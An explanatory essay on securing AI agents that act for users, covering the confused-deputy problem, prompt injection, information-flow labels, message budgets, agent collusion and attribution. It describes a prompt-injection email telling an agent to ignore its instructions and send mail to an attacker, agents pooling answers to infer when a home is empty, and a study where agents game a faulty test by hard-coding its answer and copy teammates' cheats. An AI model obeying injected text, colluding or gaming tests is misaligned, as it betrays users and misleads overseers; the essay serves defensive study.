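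Bob's agent has authority over his calendar and email, and it also acts on requests from other people's agents. One of those requests could lead it to use Bob's authority in a way he didn't intend. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar problem with a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler belonged to a company that rented out computer time. It had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

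Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. The solution was to use capabilities, tickets that both identify an object and give access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, and the compiler would use its own ticket for the statistics. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to that file.

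Now suppose Mallory's agent, which Bob's policy allows to make contact, asks Bob's agent to look up Bob's next hospital appointment in his email so that their meeting does not clash with it. Mallory has no right to read Bob's email, but Bob's agent does. Bob's software could follow Hardy's approach and handle requests from other people in a separate process that has access only to the times when Bob is free. That process could not reveal the appointment, whatever Mallory's agent sent it.

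Language models make such confusion more likely because they receive instructions and data in the same stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

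Syros and colleagues list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal of SAGA in their NDSS slides, and in their paper they suggest combining SAGA with other tools that provide it. This division of work is reasonable, since the Provider never sees what agents write to each other. But on its own, SAGA limits a hijacked agent's contacts without preventing the hijacking.

Fides addresses this problem with a second label that marks data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. The agent may take a consequential action, such as sending money, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. To let the agent keep working, Fides stores untrusted text where the planning model cannot see it. A separate model with no tools can read the text and answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request.

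Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer from the separate model, because one bit leaves almost no room for hidden instructions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a single "yes" can still do serious damage if the question is whether a confidential draft is approved for release. They argue that the system should also check what each source is authorised to decide. For example, a company directory may supply a partner's address, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else cannot add a recipient.

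A strict ban on untrusted influence would also block much of the useful contact between agents. Every message from Alice's agent is untrusted to Bob, but its purpose is to get Bob's agent to do something. Bob would have to decide in advance which actions an outside agent may trigger, such as proposing a meeting time, and have his agent ask him about the rest.

### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. Without checks on the labels, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With the checks, none did, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks in three of the four settings:

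| Setting | Basic agent without checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

These figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and current models would probably do better. But a better model cannot complete a task that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how a prompt injection works.

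*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons favour the undefended agent, because in practice a person would have to approve many of its actions. Labels can show which actions are safe without approval. On the same set of tasks, basic information-flow control cut approvals by up to a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

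They also built an agent, Prudentia, that takes the rules into account when it plans. It can ask the user to vouch for a document rather than approve each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. But if the user overlooks a malicious instruction in the email, the agent may carry it out without asking again.

Restrictions can also build up as agents share data, because combining labels can make them stricter but never looser. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this "label creep" in groups of 5 to 20 agents, without running a language model. The simulation treated everything an agent did after handling sensitive data as sensitive.

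Groups with more direct links between agents had less label creep (a correlation of −0.96 across nine layouts). In sparser groups, messages had to pass through intermediaries, which then became sensitive too. But somebody has to monitor every link, and if all the agents can contact each other, five agents have 10 links and twenty have 190.

This conflicts with strict contact policies. If Carol and Alice block direct contact but still need to coordinate through Bob, his agent picks up restrictions from both and can do less for everyone else.

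Using more agents and giving only a few of them the sensitive tools also reduced label creep. No layout eliminated it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels (declassification). For example, Carol could let Bob's agent tell anyone whether she is free on Friday, but not where she will be.

### One message can be enough

Avizheh and colleagues justify message budgets mainly as a way to limit costs and reduce flooding. Budgets protect secrets much less effectively, because both MAGIQ and SAGA count messages regardless of content, and a single reply can contain a password or a medical diagnosis.

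Even restricting Bob's agent to yes-or-no answers would not stop Mallory's agent from learning a random 16-digit number. Such a number contains about 53 bits of information, since log₂(10¹⁶) ≈ 53.2, so Mallory's agent could find it with 54 questions that each halve the remaining possibilities. If Bob allows Mallory's agent 15 contacts with 10 requests each, it can ask 150 questions.

A smaller budget would stop this slow method and give Bob more time to notice the questions. It would not help if his agent revealed the whole number at once. The safest approach is to ensure that the process that answers other people's agents has no access to the number.

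### Agents that share keys or compare notes

Syros and colleagues argue that an agent's copy, or an accomplice that has its keys, can do only what the original could. This is right about permissions, but it leaves other things uncontrolled:

| What the agents do | What still limits them | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| An agent copies itself | The original's permissions and budgets | How many copies are running, and where |
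| An agent gives its keys to an accomplice | The first agent's permissions and budgets | Who is really asking |
| Several permitted agents compare notes | Each agent's own budget | How much they learn in total |

Storing the private key in a chip that never releases it would stop an agent from giving the key away. But the agent could still accept messages from an accomplice and send them as its own, and Bob's agent would see no difference.

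Stopping agents from pooling what they learn is harder to do because every agent may be following the rules. Suppose one agent asks which week Bob is at a conference, another asks whether his partner is going too, and a third asks for his delivery address. Each request could be reasonable, but a burglar with all three answers would know when Bob's home will be empty.

MAGIQ's security model assumes that agents may collude, but it aims to guarantee only that each agent stays within its own limits, whatever the agents learn together. Bob's agent could keep a record of everything it had disclosed, much as one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey does across tasks. But Bob does not know which agents are working together, so to be safe his agent would have to treat all strangers as one person. An honest stranger might then get no answer because of what others had already asked.

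### Who sent it, and did they mean to?

MAGIQ is meant to let users trace each message to an agent and its owner, who could then be held legally responsible. But a valid signature would show only that somebody had used the agent's key. It would look the same whether the owner ordered the message, the agent misunderstood a harmless instruction, a website hijacked the agent, or a thief copied the key.

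Investigators would need a signed record of Alice's instruction and a log of what her agent read before it acted. These would contain a lot of private information, and Alice could alter a log kept on her own laptop. Attribution is still useful without proof of intent, because Bob can use it to learn which agent to block and whom to contact. Owners who have to answer for their agents also have a reason to supervise them.

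### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from agents they are supposed to work with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their designs and predictions in advance.

Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions prohibited code that targeted particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents cheated by making their programs produce the test's wrong answer.

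In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. The main results, for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, were:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
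| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was no example to follow, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

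When the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid suggests two reasons for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the cheat shows them how to pass a test that honest code cannot. Both probably matter. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label had an effect, but most agents still copied the method.

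Agents could also carry the habit over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one accepted. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code had an "accepted" label. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

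The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with labels. Vaid planted the first cheater but did not choose which agents cheated later, so agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the rest in other ways. In a separate experiment, for example, seeing six honest teammates fail was enough to make 14% of agents cheat.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a chat message naming the faulty test and repeating the rule reduced cheating to 20%. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems run hidden tests before accepting any work.

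A contact policy would not have stopped the agents from copying each other's bad behaviour, because they were meant to see each other's work. A small message budget would not have helped much either, since one example was often enough. All the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and the agents worked on shared projects, so the results do not show how often calendar or shopping agents with different owners would do the same.

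### One goal, several plans

An honest agent can follow every rule and still do something its user would not want. Users usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the method. Zhou and Zhang argue that different methods need different permissions.

In their example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records. It could process the records on the user's own computer, or collect a broader set of data and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose both reports would be good enough. A system that considered only the second plan might find that every permission it requested was necessary, even though the first plan would disclose much less.

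Zhou and Zhang therefore want agents to consider permissions when they choose a plan. Let Π be the set of plans that would achieve the goal well enough, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions the user has granted. The agent should look for a plan such that:

π ∈ Π and A(π) ⊆ G

If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much information each exposes against its cost and the effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific extra permission or propose a more modest result. The choice isn't always clear, since one plan might need access to sensitive files on the user's computer while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company.

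Contact policies cannot distinguish between plans that involve the same agents but reveal different amounts of information. If Alice wants to have dinner with Bob, her agent could ask his for three free evenings and compare them with her calendar. It could also send Bob's agent her entire calendar and let it choose. The second plan may need fewer messages, so a tight message budget could encourage Alice's agent to reveal more.

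More detailed rules would help only if the software preserved the details. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The system records this limit correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending email in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and, without any record of the limit, cannot refuse other recipients on that basis.

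One proposal is for each tool to come with an "effect contract", which lists the data it may read or send, the possible recipients and the changes it may make. Software could compare the contract with the user's policy before the agent runs the tool. The contract would have to be complete, and somebody would have to update it whenever the tool changed.

The policy covers only what Alice thought to include. She might let her agent tell Bob's agent which evenings she is free. If she is free on Friday but has told Bob she is busy because she does not want to see him, her agent can offer him Friday without breaking any rule.
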